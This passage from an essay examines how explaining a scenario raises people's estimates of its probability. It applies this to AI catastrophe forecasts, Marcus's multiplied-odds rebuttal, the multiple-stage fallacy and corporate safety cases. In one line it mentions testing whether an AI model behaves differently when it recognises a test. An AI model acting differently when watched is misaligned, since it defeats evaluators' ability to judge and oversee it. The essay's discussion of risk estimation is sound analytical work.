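Marcus supposes that the scenario requires eight things to happen and gives each a 5% chance, which he describes as generous. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 26 billion. He concludes that the chance of AI replacing us within a decade, as the story describes, is "indistinguishable from zero", and that being hit by an asteroid is far more likely.

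Marcus treats the eight conditions as independent for simplicity, but they are not even roughly independent. If AI agents become reliable enough to do most AI research, better memory and training methods become more likely too, because a large AI workforce would be trying to invent them. If the first condition has a 5% chance, and each later one has a 70% chance once the earlier ones are met, the probability of all eight is about 0.4%. That is still low, but it is about a hundred million times higher than Marcus's figure.

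The calculation also covers only one route to catastrophe. The story includes a theft by China, an agent that arrives in September and human-like pets that eventually replace humanity, but a catastrophe doesn't require any of these details. Marcus's argument is therefore a much better reason to doubt the story than to doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A famous example is *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015), in which the forecaster Nate Silver divided Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won. His win alone doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances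 in the fifth should be better than even.

People who expect a catastrophe can make the same mistake about safety. They might say that humanity has to avoid eight separate disasters, give it a 90% chance of avoiding each, and conclude that it has only a 43% chance of avoiding them all. But a government competent enough to prevent the first disaster is more likely to prevent the others.

The way a writer divides up a possibility can therefore raise or lower a reader's estimate of its probability. Listing many routes to a catastrophe tends to make it seem more likely, just as doctors judged a diagnosis more likely when it was named. Dividing one route into many steps and multiplying their probabilities makes it seem less likely. A careful reader would ask how the steps depend on each other and which routes are missing before accepting either result.

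### An estimate in odds

Researchers' measurements give some idea of how large the effect could be for readers and listeners. At the Harvard event, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which is an increase in odds from 1.02 to 1.32, or a factor of about 1.3. In the main AI Impacts poll, the average rose from 24% to about 25.3%, which increased the odds by a factor of about 1.07.

Average probabilities convert to odds only roughly. If two people give estimates of 10% and 90%, multiplying each person's odds by 1.3 raises their average from 50% to only about 52.4%. If both start at 50%, it raises their average to 56.5%. The Harvard audience gave a wide range of answers and most people didn't change theirs, so the typical effect on those who did was larger than 1.3.

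The poll may also understate how much a story can raise confidence. One reader of the AI Impacts post remembered its arguments as having no concrete examples, and that lack could have made them seem incomplete. In the experiments that weren't about AI, short explanations supplied by someone else raised confidence by a factor of about 1.6, and baseball followers who explained a Montreal Expos victory themselves raised the odds they gave it by a factor of about 2.6.

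If such a rise came entirely from the experience of explaining, and not from good reasons, we could correct for it by dividing a person's odds by the same factor. The table shows the result for four estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

| Current estimate | After removing a factor of 1.07 | After removing 1.3 | After removing 1.6 | After removing 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
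| 25% | 24% | 20% | 17% | 11% |
| 50% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 28% |
| 90% | 89% | 87% | 85% | 78% |

Someone whose estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe fell from 50% to 28%, the largest correction, would still have good reason to care about AI safety. The smaller corrections, which come from studies of AI arguments, would hardly change what anyone should do.

The same correction can matter more for arguments about safety, because developers need to show that the risk is very low. If a reviewer reads a safety case and becomes 99% sure that a system is safe, removing a factor of 2.6 from the odds lowers that confidence to 97.4% and raises the estimated risk from 1% to 2.6%. A company that could accept a 1% risk might not be able to accept 2.6%. No study has measured how much a safety case changes a reviewer's confidence, so the factor of 2.6 is only an illustration here.

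The Harvard shift also can't explain why the audience was already so worried before the event. AI researchers answering a similar question averaged 16.2%. Moving from there to the audience's initial 50.5% means multiplying the odds by about 5.3, which would take six or seven events as persuasive as the one with Soares. People might have heard that many arguments over the years, but the event had less effect on those who already knew the subject, so each further argument would probably add less.

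Kestin and Soares also report that, before the event, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk didn't give significantly higher estimates than people who had heard little. If years of hearing explanations had steadily raised people's estimates, those who had heard more should have started higher. However, all the attendees had chosen to come to an event about AI killing everyone, and newcomers who weren't already worried may have stayed at home.

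An effect of this size also couldn't account for most of the disagreement between informed people. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an AI catastrophe and the median concerned participant gave 20%. Their odds differed by a factor of about 200. Suppose explaining had multiplied the concerned group's odds by 2.6 and divided the sceptics' odds by 2.6. Correcting for both would still leave a factor of about 30 between their odds.

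These figures aren't strict upper limits. At Harvard, Kestin's objections may have lowered people's estimates while following Soares's explanation raised them, so the effect of following the explanation could have been larger than the overall change. But some of the change must have come from people learning facts or hearing good reasons. For someone who meets a single argument about AI catastrophe, a sensible guess is that following the explanation multiplies the odds by between 1 and 1.3. A long and vivid story might multiply them by more, perhaps as much as 1.6.

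### Readers and authors

These estimates apply to people who spend a few minutes or an hour with an argument. Nobody has studied how people's judged probabilities change when they spend ten years explaining why AI will cause a catastrophe, or why a company's AI systems are safe.

Authors may be more affected than readers. In Davies's experiments, people who wrote an explanation kept more of their belief after Davies discredited the outcome than people who read one. Authors also return to the same outcome repeatedly, and many work with colleagues who expect it too. In the first half of 2024, Lifland's forecast moved three years earlier, partly, he thinks, because he was spending a lot of time around people who expected powerful AI sooner.

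We can't estimate the effect on authors by compounding the effect on readers. Ten increases by a factor of 1.3 would multiply someone's odds by almost 14, but the tenth explanation of the same outcome is unlikely to have as much effect as the first. Authors also hear more objections than their readers. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how a situation might develop, and on comments from more than 100 people. Some of those people presumably suggested other ways the future could go.

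Authors' high confidence is also not evidence of the effect, because most authors would have had unusual opinions even if explaining had no effect on anyone. People usually start writing about a danger because they already think it is serious, and people who think AI will probably be safe are more willing to help build it. Researchers could learn more by asking people for their estimates of the risk before they start working on AI risk or safety cases, then following them for several years alongside similar people who took other jobs.

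Safety cases may need more scrutiny than catastrophe stories, because the people who write them often work for the company that wants to release the system. Wanting the system to be safe can raise their confidence that it is, on top of any effect of explaining why it would be. People who warn of a catastrophe have interests too, such as their reputations and their organisations' funding, but few of them can want the catastrophe to happen.

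### Why a biased origin doesn't refute an argument

If we thought that explaining had doubled the odds an author gives to a catastrophe, we should read a stated probability of 50% as about 33%. This corrects only the author's number and doesn't apply to the reasons the author gives.

An engineer who has spent years arguing that a dam will fail may well be too sure of it. But if she says there is a crack in the north wall, someone can measure it, and its width doesn't depend on how she came to look for it. Similarly, testers can check whether an AI model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The result is evidence about the model regardless of how the person who suggested the test feels or who employs them.

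An author's bias matters more when readers can't check the reasons, as with much of the *AI 2027* scenario after its first two years. Readers then have to rely partly on the author's judgement, and they have fair reason to rely on it less if the author has a long habit of explaining one outcome. They can also fairly ask what the author left out, since someone looking for ways a system could fail may not mention evidence that it is safe.

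This doesn't favour either side. A sceptic who dismisses warnings because their authors have talked themselves into them would have to dismiss safety cases for the same reason. The sceptic's own confidence may also have grown through years of explaining why the warnings are wrong.
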